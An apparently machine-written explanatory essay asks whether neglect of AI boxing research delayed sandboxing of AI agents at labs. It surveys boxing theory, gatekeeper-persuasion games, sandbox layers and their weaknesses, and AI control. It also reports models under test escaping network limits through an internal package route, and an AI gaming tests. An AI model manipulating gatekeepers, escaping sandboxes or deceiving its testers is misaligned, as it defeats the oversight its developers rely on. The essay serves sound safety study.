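# Did the neglect of AI boxing research delay practical sandboxing at AI labs?

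## What boxing, sandboxing and control mean, and what would count as a delay

AI boxing means confining an artificial intelligence so that it can affect the world only through a few restricted channels, such as a text screen that one person reads. Writers on AI safety discussed it from about 2002, mostly for systems that would match or exceed human intelligence, and many came to doubt that it could work. Two decades later, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic began selling agents, which are models that take actions over many steps through tools such as a command line or a web browser. Isolating those agents from the rest of a computer and from the internet is now routine engineering work.

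The simplest causal story connecting the two periods is that safety researchers dismissed boxing, so nobody pressed the AI companies ("labs") to contain their models, and the labs were unprepared when agents arrived. Lone Pine, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, gave a version of this story after OpenAI connected ChatGPT to outside services through plugins. In that version, early critics persuaded technologists that a box would not hold a dangerous AI, so the technologists stopped bothering with boxes, and safety researchers were then dismayed to see models go online. Lone Pine thought nobody could know whether a strong push for boxing would have delayed such products by a year or two. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a narrower complaint in *Option control*. He argues that pessimism about boxing, along with some other arguments, led people working on AI alignment (giving AI systems the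 goals their makers intend) to give too little attention to restricting what an AI is able to do, especially for systems near human level.

### Boxing, sandboxing and AI control

The terms overlap in everyday use. They differ mainly in what the defender assumes about the thing inside.

People who write about boxing assume that the AI may be smarter than its keepers and hostile to them. They therefore want to restrict everything that leaves the box, including conversation, because the AI might persuade the gatekeeper, the person who decides what it may send out or whether to release it. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) sets two requirements for a container for artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly human ability at most cognitive tasks): the AGI must not tamper with its surroundings without authorisation, and its developers' observations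 during tests must be accurate. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) treats boxing, containment and confinement as the same thing. Containment can also mean keeping an AI system's effects inside a boundary by any means, and this wider sense is the useful one for comparing boxing with what labs do now.

Sandboxing comes from ordinary computer security, where it is used to contain untrusted code, which may be malicious or just faulty. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), a sandbox limits a program to the resources it has been explicitly allowed. For an agent, that means a restricted view of the file system, bounded network access and no passwords or keys unless specifically granted. The paper adds that a sandbox works only if every relevant effect passes through it.

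The model often runs outside an agent's sandbox. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes AISI's own setup, in which the testing software sits outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands in to run there. The sandboxes in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) are similar. They are cloud-hosted virtual machines, cut off from other systems, where a model's chosen actions run. This kind of sandbox limits what the model's commands can touch, but not what the model writes to the person reading its answers, which was half of the boxing theorists' worry.

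AI control is the newest of the three. *AI Control*, by Redwood Research, the group that introduced the field, defines an AI as controlled if it cannot cause damage even when it is egregiously misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict badly with those of its developers. The model may be misaligned, but it does real work and so needs real access, while something else, often a weaker model that the developers trust more, monitors it. Researchers then ask whether the model could defeat the safeguards, which can include a sandbox, if it tried. According to *ControlConf 2026* (2026), a conference report from the research organisation FAR.AI, this is easier to test by experiment than whether the model is well-intentioned.

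These assumptions have begun to merge. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents, trusts the host machine's kernel (the core of its operating system) and treats kernel flaws as out of scope, as is normal when handling untrusted code. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), published six months later, is also a systems security paper, but its assumptions are close to those of boxing. It assumes an agent that may be hostile from the outset, has already escaped its sandbox and taken over the operating system around it, and may be colluding with the host. A lab could therefore be well equipped against careless code but not against a hostile model, so a verdict on delay has to specify which threat it covers.

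### The layers of isolation

AISI sorts the standard methods of isolation along three axes: tooling (which tools the model may use), host (whether it can escape to the machine running the sandbox) and network (which other systems it can reach). Process limits, containers and virtual machines belong to the host axis, listed roughly from weakest to strongest. Egress control and air gaps, which are stricter, belong to the network axis. A container with no internet connection may well be safer than a virtual machine with an open one.

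Process limits are rules, enforced by the kernel, about which folders a single program may read or write, which network ports it may use, and which requests it may make to the kernel. They stop a stray command from wiping a home directory or reading a private key. They also add little startup time. In Wang and Zheng's comparison, a program starts in about 6 milliseconds under their process sandbox and about 300 milliseconds in a Docker container. But the program still calls the host's kernel directly, so a flaw in the kernel can make the rules ineffective. Babcock and colleagues noted in 2016 that such vulnerabilities were still being found.

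A container gives a program its own apparent file system, process list and network, but it shares the host's kernel. As *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out, a kernel flaw in one container is therefore a flaw in every container on the machine. Containers also need prepared system images and some administration, and a delay of a few hundred milliseconds is noticeable when an agent runs dozens of short commands a minute. Some engineers add gVisor, which places a second kernel between the program and the real one but reduces speed and compatibility. Anthropic runs code for its claude.ai chat product in containers with gVisor, according to its engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026). The agent there has no lasting workspace and cannot see the user's own files, which keeps the risk to the user low but also limits what the agent can do.

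A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to defeat the software that runs the machine. In Wang and Zheng's comparison, small virtual machines called microVMs start in about 100 milliseconds, faster than Docker, so a stronger boundary is not always slower. Virtual machines have other drawbacks. When Anthropic ran Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer, any start-up failure made the product unusable, and customers' security software could not see inside the machine. *SideKernel* (2026) accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but doubts that every mechanism can be ranked on the same scale. Seatbelt, the process sandbox in Apple's macOS, shares the host kernel but enforces its policy inside that kernel. How it compares depends on the threat model, which states the attackers and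 failures a defence has to stop.

Abdollahi and colleagues tested a stronger version that puts the agent in one virtual machine and the software that checks its requests in another, and uses hardware to keep the two apart. File access and short messages slowed by less than 15%, while network bandwidth fell by half or more.

Egress control means rules on which outside addresses a sandboxed program may contact, usually a list of approved domains. It can stop a program from sending stolen files to a stranger's server. But agents have good reasons to go online, such as calling the model provider, fetching software packages and reading documentation. Approving an address also allows everything a program can do there, which is why Anthropic came to regard its list as a grant of capabilities rather than just a filter on destinations. OpenAI switched off the internet for some tasks but left its models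 a route to an internally hosted package store so that they could install software. In 2026, models under test used that route to get online.

An air gap, the physical separation of a computer from all outside networks, removes the route altogether. It also removes most of an agent's usefulness, since an isolated agent cannot book travel or query a live online database. Babcock and colleagues were unenthusiastic about air gaps even for research, because an air gap burdens developers heavily, does not protect the integrity of test results, and tempts staff to make unofficial connections when they run into technical problems.

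### Four links that must all hold

The neglect of boxing can have delayed practical sandboxing only if four things are true: researchers did neglect boxing, continued research could have produced something that labs turned out to lack, labs would have been willing to adopt it, and sandboxing arrived later or was weaker than needed. If each has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 24%.

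| Link | Evidence that bears on it | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers neglected boxing | Publication and funding record; statements made at the time | Steady output, perhaps under other names |
| More research would have produced something labs lacked | Boxing papers set beside labs' later needs; history of computer security | Existing tools that already met those needs |
| Labs would have adopted it | Published lab practice; hiring and threat models of security teams | Labs leaving cheap, known measures unused |
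| Sandboxing came later or weaker than the need | Dated lab practice; incident reports | Isolation that arrived with each new ability |

Evidence that researchers dismissed boxing is easy to find. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier report of a "general consensus" among researchers that confinement is impossible to maintain. But that consensus concerned powerful systems, so a researcher could share it and still study how to contain weaker ones for a few years. Finding out whether people actually stopped working on boxing requires checking the record of papers and grants.

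The sources disagree about what further research might have produced. Babcock and colleagues judged that no security mechanism, in its existing form, was quite adequate for AGI. *Detecting Synthetic Phenomenology in a Contained Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) called containment essentially a cybersecurity concern that no branch of cybersecurity was in a position to address. AISI, writing in August 2025 about far more modest systems, described running untrusted programs as a mature problem but still found the available sandboxes for AI tests inadequate. Some, for example, ran Python code securely but gave the agent no internet or file system, so AISI built its own toolkit. Anthropic reports that gVisor and the kernel's process limits had withstood well-resourced attackers since long before agents existed, and that a network proxy Anthropic had written itself was the part that failed.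 Since strong isolation tools already existed, if boxing research could have given labs anything, it was probably the parts that connect those tools and the knowledge of how to put them together.

The claim that neglecting boxing research delayed sandboxing looks weakest on whether labs would have been willing to use the results, a problem the boxing researchers saw themselves. Babcock and colleagues sorted containment measures by how much they burden developers. "Light" measures take about as much effort as adopting a software library, "medium" ones noticeably compromise performance or ease of development, and "heavy" ones severely hinder the work. Babcock and colleagues expected developers at that time to need, and to accept, only light measures, and thought the heavy proposals in earlier papers were too burdensome for competitive projects. A decade of further work on heavy containment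 might therefore have produced designs that no lab would use. The claim is much more plausible if the missing work was on light containment.

A convenient measure of delay is adoption lag, the time between giving models a new ability to act and isolating that ability by default. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had such a lag. At launch, it required users to approve every file change, command and network request. Within weeks users were tiring of the prompts, and Anthropic later added a process sandbox. Anthropic built the sandbox on Seatbelt and on bubblewrap, an existing Linux tool, so a lack of technology is a poor explanation for the lag, and a lack of attention might be a better one.

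If a model gets out of its sandbox, the sandbox was too weak for that model. The breach is evidence of delay only if the model exploited the lack of a safeguard that developers had the resources to add, and that they knew about or would have known about if boxing research had continued.

The answer may also differ for tooling, norms and expertise. Tooling is the software, and labs could borrow from half a century of computer security to build it. Norms are shared expectations, such as that no agent gets open internet access by default, or that a lab publishes how it isolates a model under test. Lone Pine's question was about norms, specifically whether labs would have felt more reluctant. Expertise is people who know how to plan for a program that looks for gaps in its own confinement. AISI treated software and know-how as separate needs when it released its toolkit, adding a written protocol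 because tools can be unhelpful without guidance on when to use them. Neglect could have delayed labs' expertise by years without delaying their tooling at all.

### Rival explanations

Perhaps labs had no agent sandboxes in 2018 because they had nothing to contain. Before the 2020s, few models could run commands or browse the web on their own, and a program that only plays a board game or completes a sentence has little need for a sandbox. If so, the absence of sandboxes was not a delay, and labs should have started isolating agents soon after agents appeared. A long adoption lag in the 2020s would count against this as the full explanation.

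Commercial pressure is a second possible explanation, because labs compete on usefulness and agents are more useful with more access. Anthropic says that by May 2026 it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, an idea it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier. It says this changed because restricting agents meant giving up more as they became more capable. *ControlConf 2026* records a hypothesis from the conference's opening talk that the constraint is labs' willingness to trade capability for safety, not a shortage of techniques. If commercial pressure determined when labs adopted safety measures, they should have left known measures unused while the drawbacks outweighed the commercial benefits, and adopted them once the benefits were larger. Claude Code's sandbox fits the second half of that pattern, since it let the agent work with far fewer interruptions.

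Alternatively, computer security may have supplied the tools anyway, with lab engineers taking what they needed from cloud computing and malware analysis. Writing about boxing would then have made little difference. Technology firms have isolated their sandboxes from the internet "for a generation", according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). If so, lab sandboxes should be traceable to gVisor, microVMs and kernel features, with few borrowings from the boxing papers.

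All of these explanations could be true together, and each weakens a different part of the causal claim. The absence of agents undercuts the idea that sandboxing came late, commercial pressure undercuts the idea that more research would have led labs to adopt it, and borrowed tools undercut the idea that more research was needed. Commercial pressure is the hardest to separate from neglect, because outside criticism is one of the few things that can make an unsafe product bad for business. If safety researchers had spent the 2010s insisting on containment, labs might have weighed their options differently when the first agents were ready to ship.

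## What boxing theory proposed between 2002 and 2017

Before 2016, people who wrote about boxing mostly discussed whether a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could talk its way out, and they offered very little that an engineer could install. In two papers in 2016 and 2017, James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy reviewed the security software of the day and called for specific tools. Any claim that labs lost something when interest in boxing faded has to rest mainly on those two papers and what might have followed them.

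### The AI-box experiment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI risk, shaped the debate in 2002. He was answering people who proposed keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with a single text channel to its programmers, until the programmers were convinced it was safe. Yudkowsky expected an AI much smarter than its programmers to convince them whether or not it was safe. He offered a game to anyone who could not imagine letting the AI out. One person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, and they talk in a private chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper has not released the AI by the end, the AI player pays a small sum. Yudkowsky played the AI twice that year, with $10 at stake against Nathan Russell in March and $20 against David McFadzean in July, and both gatekeepers let him out.

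Those two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time, and Yudkowsky wrote fuller ones afterwards. The AI player may lie and use any argument, but may not offer the gatekeeper anything real, such as money. The gatekeeper must keep talking, may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and must decide without consulting friends. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper deliberately releases it. Accepting the blueprint for a dangerous machine does not count as a release, and neither does granting an "input-only" internet connection that can in fact send requests anywhere. So the game leaves out the technical leaks that sandboxes exist to stop, including one much like the route by which models under test got online in 2026.

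The players may reveal only who won, unless both agree to say more. Yudkowsky wanted this secrecy so that outsiders, not knowing what happened to the gatekeeper, could not convince themselves that they would have resisted. If the players reported honestly, two people gave in to an ordinary human in a text chat. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the same arguments would work on other people, or whether a gatekeeper had some motive outside the rules, such as a wish to publicise the danger. The sample is also tiny. Knowledge (XXG)'s *AI capability control*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, mentions three later games, two of which Yudkowsky lost. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, and wrote a new set of rules after finding the existing ones lacking. Results like these show that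 persuasion is possible, but they cannot be used to estimate how often a gatekeeper would fail. Yudkowsky calls his own results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

An engineer could not have built much on this. Knowing that the person at the terminal is a weak point is useful, but without transcripts nobody could train staff to resist the arguments that worked. Fifteen years later, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* still reported that nobody had explored countermeasures. The most practical part of Yudkowsky's page is a list of variants he had not tried. In one, a majority of a committee must agree to free the AI. In another, the gatekeeper can physically open the box but has no authority to do so. Organisations that guard money or weapons already divide power in this way, and a lab could have copied the practice without knowing anything about AI.

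### Oracles and restricted answers

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Even a perfect box lets the answers out, and people act on them. For an engineer, the proposal amounts to building a product that answers questions and has no other means of acting. The chatbots that labs released before adding tools were roughly like this, though they talked to the general public rather than to a few trained operators.

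Yampolskiy (2012), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, wanted a much narrower channel. He ranked ways of communicating with a boxed AI by how much information they carry, and proposed asking only "safe questions", which a human could answer without help, given enough time. For example, a scientist with two candidate cures for cancer, each needing about three years of work, might ask which to try first. A wrong answer would delay the cure by three years, which could have happened without the AI. The answer is also just one of two options, which leaves almost no room for a hidden message. Yampolskiy did not expect this to hold a superintelligence forever, but hoped his protocol might delay the harm while people still got some benefit from the machine.

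Babcock and colleagues later listed restricted answers among their "expensive strategies". The drawback is that operators can learn only a little from each answer. Suppose they may ask the AI ten questions, each with four possible answers that they wrote beforehand. Each answer carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so ten answers carry at most 20 bits, and the AI could send 4¹⁰ = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different messages.

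A limit of 20 bits per session severely restricts a manipulative AI. Plain text normally takes 8 bits per character, so 20 bits is two and a half characters. The AI cannot send a persuasive speech, a blueprint or working malicious code. It can still give bad advice, because one answer is enough to recommend a harmful design. The limit holds only if nothing else about the answers varies, such as how long they take to arrive. It also covers only one session, and a hundred sessions carry 2,000 bits, enough for a short paragraph.

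By the same arithmetic, the system is nearly useless for most work. A program of 100 lines, with 40 characters to a line, takes 32,000 bits before compression, so the AI would need 1,600 sessions to deliver it. The operators also have to know the possible answers before they ask, so the AI can never suggest something they had not thought of. It could help them choose from a long list, since 20 bits can identify one compound in a library of a million. But a company that accepted this limit could not sell a coding assistant, let alone an agent.

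Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) listed boxing as one of several ways to restrict what an AI can do. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarises the others as incentives (making the AI depend on rewards that humans control), stunting (giving it poor hardware or data) and tripwires (shutting it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous). Bostrom contrasts these methods with attempts to shape what the AI wants. He spends much of the discussion on how well-meant controls could backfire, and argues that even a minimal communication channel cannot fully guarantee safety. Tripwires were the closest of these methods to something an engineer could build, because computer-security teams already used intrusion-detection software.

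### Containers for testing

Babcock and colleagues started from a more practical situation, in which a team has built what may be an AGI and wants to test it before use, but the tests may themselves be unsafe. Their container is meant only for that stage. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* accepts that containment is not a long-term solution and treats it as a tool for developing AI systems that have acceptable goals, or that at least let people correct them. The paper credits Yampolskiy with progress on limiting what an AGI can say to its operators, but reports that researchers had done essentially no work on stopping an AGI from tampering with data or hacking its way to the internet.

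In slides for a talk on the first paper, Babcock and colleagues list seven things that a container has to guarantee:

- The computer runs only the code that its operators want, in the places they want.
- Information has no unexpected way in or out.
- Log files and debugging information are accurate.
- Tripwires work reliably.
- Operators can repeat a run exactly.
- Operators can reset the machine securely, with nothing left behind in its hardware.
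- One test cannot affect another.

Most of the items on this list are meant to protect the tests, since a system that can alter its own logs can pass any test. Only some of them address escape.

*Guidelines* surveys air gaps, process sandboxes and virtual machines, as well as two less familiar mechanisms, programming languages and emulators. Some languages, such as Java, can restrict what a program can express so that it cannot reach outside its allotted area. Emulators, which malware analysts used heavily, imitate a processor one instruction at a time. This gives an observer great control but runs very slowly.

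All of these tools had weaknesses. The paper's three authors searched a public database of software vulnerabilities and found critical flaws from the previous two years in every major virtualisation or sandboxing product they checked. The popular machine-learning packages for Python and Lua contained parts written in C, which the protections of a safer language do not cover. Machine learning also depends on graphics processors, which virtual machines handled badly. The drivers for these processors are enormous and need low-level access to the hardware. A large model would also run on many computers at once, and the existing sandboxes were not designed to confine one program spread across a cluster.

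Babcock and colleagues responded by recommending that a container combine different kinds of tools, so that a flaw in one would not compromise the whole container, and that intrusion detection alert developers to failed escape attempts. In their slides, they predicted that all AGI experiments would take place on connected computers "so developers can get work done", and suggested routers that limit where messages to and from the AGI can travel. Labs later arrived at much the same approach of restricting network access without removing it.

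Their tripwires were either technical or semantic. A technical tripwire responds to facts about the running program, such as corrupted data or a change to its own code. A semantic tripwire responds to the content of the AI's thoughts, such as a plan to deceive its developers. *Guidelines* judged that nobody could yet design a semantic tripwire in detail, because the algorithms of a real AGI mostly did not exist. It also warned that developers might start to ignore a tripwire that gave false alarms.

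One recommendation in *Guidelines* is to keep certain information from the AGI, such as personal details about the researchers, books on psychology and negotiation, and manuals for the software that confines it. The paper describes this as feasible because researchers control everything that a contained AI learns from, but says it conflicts with teaching an AI what people value, which requires a lot of information about people. Labs later trained language models on huge collections of public text that discuss all these subjects at length, so any lab that wanted a competitive model in the 2020s would have found the advice very hard to follow.

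The software requests were modest. Babcock and colleagues asked for tools that check that only approved code is running, scripts that automatically assemble off-the-shelf software into a box, and hardened versions of debuggers and of common machine-learning libraries such as Torch, Theano and OpenAI Gym. They also wanted red-team exercises, in which people attack their own side's defences to find gaps. *Guidelines* also asks for a prototype container, with source code and instructions, that would work with graphics processors and clusters. It calls writing another sandbox from scratch premature, and urges container developers to work with AI researchers from the start. Otherwise the developers might build a secure container that nobody could use, or one that a frustrated researcher would break to get past a limitation.

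### What an engineer could have used in 2017

The recommendations vary a great deal in how much new work they required.

| Recommendation | What it needed in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Layers of virtual machines, process sandboxes and firewalls | Existing tools, plus scripts to set them up together |
| Router rules on messages to and from the AI | Existing tools |
| Records of inputs, random seeds and software versions, so that runs are repeatable | Existing tools |
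| Red-team exercises | Existing methods and some staff time |
| Intrusion detection and technical tripwires | Existing tools, adapted to an AI as the intruder |
| Hardened machine-learning libraries and debuggers | Ordinary but laborious engineering |
| Confinement that works with graphics processors and clusters | Considerable engineering and some research |
| Estimates of which flaws an AI of a given ability could find | New research |
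| Communication with proven limits on manipulation | New research |
| Tripwires that respond to an AI's plans | New research, and AI systems that did not yet exist |

A lab engineer could have implemented the proposals in the first four rows without any help from boxing theory. If labs were slow to use virtual machines or restrict network traffic, a shortage of boxing papers doesn't explain it well. Neglect is more likely to have held back the proposals in the middle rows, which required someone to write the scripts, adapt the intrusion detectors and harden the libraries. Commercial security firms had little reason to do this work for AI before AI companies were paying customers.

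Even there, a few more years of work might have gone partly to the wrong problem. Babcock and colleagues assumed that the container would hold the model itself, so they worried a lot about graphics processors and clusters. A sandbox that only runs an agent's commands often fits on a single machine and needs no graphics processor unless the task requires one. *Guidelines* called adapting sandboxes to clusters the main difficulty, but solving it would have done little for the first coding agents. That solution would matter more to a lab that feared a hostile model tampering with the machines it runs on.

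That fear still had no ready-made answer in 2025, when James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali proposed Guillotine, a design for a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines). The Berkman Klein Center (2025), which Mickens directs, describes it as an air-gapped chamber enforced by hardware, with fail-safes like those of a nuclear power plant. According to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, Guillotine borrows well-known virtualisation techniques but must also introduce "fundamentally new isolation mechanisms" because a rogue AI might study the hypervisor and the hardware beneath it. *Guidelines* had raised related concerns eight years earlier. Sustained research in between could plausibly have produced such designs sooner, although nobody can say whether a lab would have paid for one.

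### Whether the objections apply to weaker systems

Critics of boxing had four main arguments, and they aimed nearly all of them at superintelligence. Labs had to contain much weaker systems first.

The risk that an AI will talk its gatekeeper into letting it out depends on how persuasive the AI is. According to the slides, the image classifiers and similar programs of their day posed no such risk. *Guidelines* adds that few people need to talk to an AGI under test, so a lab can screen and train them, though those few might then face very clever trickery. A coding agent that asks permission before each command also has a gatekeeper, its user, and a user who is tired of prompts, as Claude Code's were, may approve a harmful command without any persuasion. The weakness that Yudkowsky pointed to therefore does affect ordinary systems, though through fatigue rather than persuasion, and the remedy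 is a boundary that does not rely on a person's attention.

The argument from unknown flaws is that all complex software has undiscovered vulnerabilities and a superintelligence would find them, so no software box can hold it. *Guidelines* largely agrees, and sees no reason to think that any existing sandbox could withstand a smarter-than-human intelligence, now or later. However, a well-maintained sandbox may hold for years against a system that cannot find new flaws, because the sandbox's developers repair the known ones. The threat depends on skill at hacking, which a system could acquire before becoming generally superintelligent. The argument therefore becomes stronger gradually as models improve, and at any given level of skill a stronger sandbox still makes escape harder.

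The trade-off between containment and usefulness applies to weak systems at least as much as to strong ones. A team that believed it had a superintelligence might accept only yes-or-no answers from it, but a team building a code-completion product would not. The objection hardly applies to light containment, such as a process sandbox that users barely notice.

Alfonseca and colleagues gave a mathematical argument that no general procedure can block every harmful run of a program while allowing every harmless one. Such a procedure would need a checker, Harm(R, D), that always correctly decides whether program R, run on data D, will harm people. For any program T and input I, we could then build a new program that runs T on I and, if T finishes, does something harmful. The new program harms people exactly when T finishes, so the checker could be used to decide whether any program eventually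 stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on sandboxes. It defines containment as perfectly separating harmful runs from harmless ones, which a sandbox does not attempt. A sandbox that blocks all network access blocks it for harmless programs too, so it is safer but less useful. One step of the proof even assumes that T cannot hurt anyone while it runs, because it is isolated from the outside world. The argument also applies to any programming system that can run arbitrary code, intelligent or not, including the phones and laptops that people use every day without a proof of safety. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this. They also accept that approximate methods could reduce the error rate to any level above zero, though they doubt that our everyday confidence in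 phones carries over to a superintelligence.

The theorem does apply to the decision to release an AI after testing it in a box, because no general method can infallibly certify that the AI is harmless. Engineers who verify train-scheduling software avoid this problem by restricting the programs and inputs they consider. Alfonseca and colleagues think this is impossible for a superintelligence that takes in the state of the whole world. A coding agent confined to one project folder is much more like the train software, because its inputs are restricted.

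### Buying time

Defenders of boxing mostly conceded that a box would fail against a superintelligence but argued that an imperfect box is still worth having. A simple calculation supports them. If a container fails in 1% of tests and the tests are independent, a lab has about a 37% chance of completing 100 tests without an escape. Cutting the failure rate to 0.1% raises that chance to about 90%. Alexey Turchin (2021) combined more than 50 confinement measures into one layered design, modelled on the safety engineering of nuclear plants. He thought the design might hold a human-level AI but not a superintelligence.

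The value of imperfect containment depends on what happens after it fails. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* that every security system eventually fails. When a narrow AI's safeguards fail, the damage is moderate and people can fix the flaw, as in ordinary cybersecurity. With a superintelligence, there might be no chance to recover. On that reasoning, imperfect containment is most valuable for weak and moderately capable systems, because defenders can learn from each escape. The older boxing literature had largely overlooked those systems.

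*Guidelines* also argues that starting only once human-level AI looked imminent would be too late. Secure systems need time, review by many independent experts and repeated repairs, and some improvements require redesigning software or hardware that takes years to replace. This argument is strong for something like Guillotine but much weaker for a set of configuration scripts, which a competent team could write in months once it had an agent to confine.

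Yampolskiy thinks labs eventually took the advice. In September 2026, he told the podcast The Great Simplification that they were doing "basically what we initially suggested" to make AI safer, though not safe. His examples were a virtual operating system, no direct access to hardware and limits on who can interact with the system. He also thought the extra time these measures provide had become less useful, because labs once tested a system before deciding whether to deploy it, and now the system may be dangerous during the test. But the resemblance between his proposals and lab practice is poor evidence that the proposals influenced the labs, because, as he said in the same interview, people who study computer viruses also isolate them in virtual environments.

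## Publications and funding: how far boxing research was abandoned

People kept publishing about boxing during the years of supposed neglect, at roughly the same rate as before. The work that stopped in 2017 was a small effort to build a container that AI researchers could install. Other people took up parts of that work from late 2023 under new names, mainly AI control.

### A dated record

The LessWrong forum's tag page for boxing, *AI Boxing (Containment)*, listed 90 posts by February 2026, the oldest from 2008. The table below counts the posts from 2010 on by year, alongside the papers whose main subject is confining an advanced AI. Later reviews cite most of these papers.

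Alfonseca and colleagues circulated their impossibility proof in 2016, five years before a journal published it. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong wrote again about oracles, and Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay proposed studying computer algebra systems as real but limited oracles. Jason Pittman and colleagues wrote *A Cyber Science Based Ontology for Artificial General Intelligence Containment* (2018) and *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018). Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter designed a boxed agent in 2019.

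| Year | Tagged posts | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3 | – |
| 2011 | 1 | – |
| 2012 | 1 | Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom; Yampolskiy |
| 2013 | 4 | – |
| 2014 | 3 | – |
| 2015 | 3 | – |
| 2016 | 0 | Babcock and colleagues; Alfonseca and colleagues |
| 2017 | 1 | *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*; Armstrong; Sarma and Hay |
| 2018 | 5 | Two by Pittman and colleagues |
| 2019 | 8 | Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter |
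| 2020 | 3 | *Detecting Synthetic Phenomenology in a Contained Artificial General Intelligence* |
| 2021 | 2 | Turchin |
| 2022 | 23 | – |
| 2023 | 13 | Redwood Research's first paper on AI control |
| 2024 | 10 | Further AI control papers |
| 2025 | 6 | Guillotine; further AI control papers |
| 2026 | 0 (to February) | Wang and Zheng; Abdollahi and colleagues |

Both columns are rough. LessWrong users apply the tags themselves, so the list includes some unrelated posts, such as a question about human working memory, and the counts aren't adjusted for the forum's growth. The *AI Boxing (Containment)* tag on the Alignment Forum, a stricter sister site for alignment researchers, had only 23 posts in September 2025. The paper column leaves out books, such as Bostrom's, and any paper that later reviewers overlooked. From 2023 it gives only examples, because the literature on control and agent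 security soon became too large to list.

Even so, some people kept writing about boxing. The tag covers 15 posts from 2010 to 2015 and 19 from 2016 to 2021, and seven of the papers date from 2016 to 2018. The jump to 23 posts in 2022 was not a reaction to ChatGPT, since 19 of them appeared before its release that November.

Ten of the 19 posts from 2016 to 2021 are about oracles, and Armstrong wrote eight of those. In 2019 he also ran a contest offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. Only one of the 90 titles announces a software prototype, and that post is from November 2025. A lab engineer who read everything under the tag in 2021 would have learned a lot about how a superintelligence might manipulate people, but very little about how to configure a virtual machine.

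At least one early post argued for practical work. *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely* (2014), by the LessWrong user Punoxysm, argued that before any runaway self-improvement, researchers would probably have several years with AGIs too weak to break out of good containment. They could use those years to run experiments, including fake opportunities to misbehave that would expose a malevolent system. The post proposed starting with ordinary computer security and dismissed the usual objection about irresistibly persuasive machines as belonging to a later stage. It received 10 points from readers, compared with 176 for Armstrong's *The AI in a box boxes you*, a 2010 puzzle about an AI that threatens its gatekeeper.

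### What the later papers worked on

Pittman and colleagues came from cybersecurity, but three of their papers offered nothing that would have helped anyone isolate an agent. The group was mostly trying to define the field's terms. *A Cyber Science Based Ontology for Artificial General Intelligence Containment* criticizes containment research for assuming that AGI would fight everyone else to the finish, and its proponents for calling for a standard framework without producing one. Ten months later, *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* still judged the field's language too undeveloped for practical application. The group's 2020 paper, *Detecting Synthetic Phenomenology in a Contained Artificial General Intelligence*, examined whether an observer could test a boxed AI for consciousness when the box also keeps out the observer's instruments.

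Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter offered the most careful design of the period, called boxed myopic artificial intelligence. A human operator sits with a computer in a sealed room, reads the AI's output and gives it rewards. The AI seeks only to maximize its total reward within the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode. If the AI persuaded the operator to go out and seize a bank on its behalf, the episode would end before the AI could gain anything from the bank. The design thus tries to remove the AI's reason for persuading anyone to do anything outside, rather than relying on the operator to resist persuasion, which had been the main weakness in Yudkowsky's games.

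They proved that, under certain assumptions, such an agent eventually has no incentive to seek power outside the room and becomes at least as good as a human at earning reward. The proof covers the agent's long-run behaviour, after it has learned an accurate model of its situation. Before then, it might wrongly believe that events outside the room could affect its reward, and act on that belief. The idealised agent in the proof also needs far more computing power than anyone has. In Babcock and colleagues' terms, this is heavy containment. The work is still a good counterexample to the claim of neglect, because it shows that established researchers took boxing seriously in 2019 and made progress on the part that critics had called hopeless.

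#### Boxing an AI inside a simulation

Another approach is to put a virtual world between the AI and the real one, so that any bad intentions show up there first. Jacob Cannell proposed this on LessWrong in 2010 and again, at much greater length, in his 2022 post *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*. A "simbox" is a simulation inhabited by AI agents that do not know they are in one. Developers would raise many agents in these worlds, observe how they treat one another, and continue with the designs that behaved altruistically.

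Cannell's security argument depends on the agents' ignorance. If the simulated world has no computers and the agents have never learned anything from outside it, they lack the concepts they would need to suspect a simulation or attack the software running it. The tests also become more informative, because an agent that does not know about a test cannot behave well merely to pass it. This addresses Babcock and colleagues' 2016 warning that an AGI would want to pass its tests even if it lacked the property they were meant to detect.

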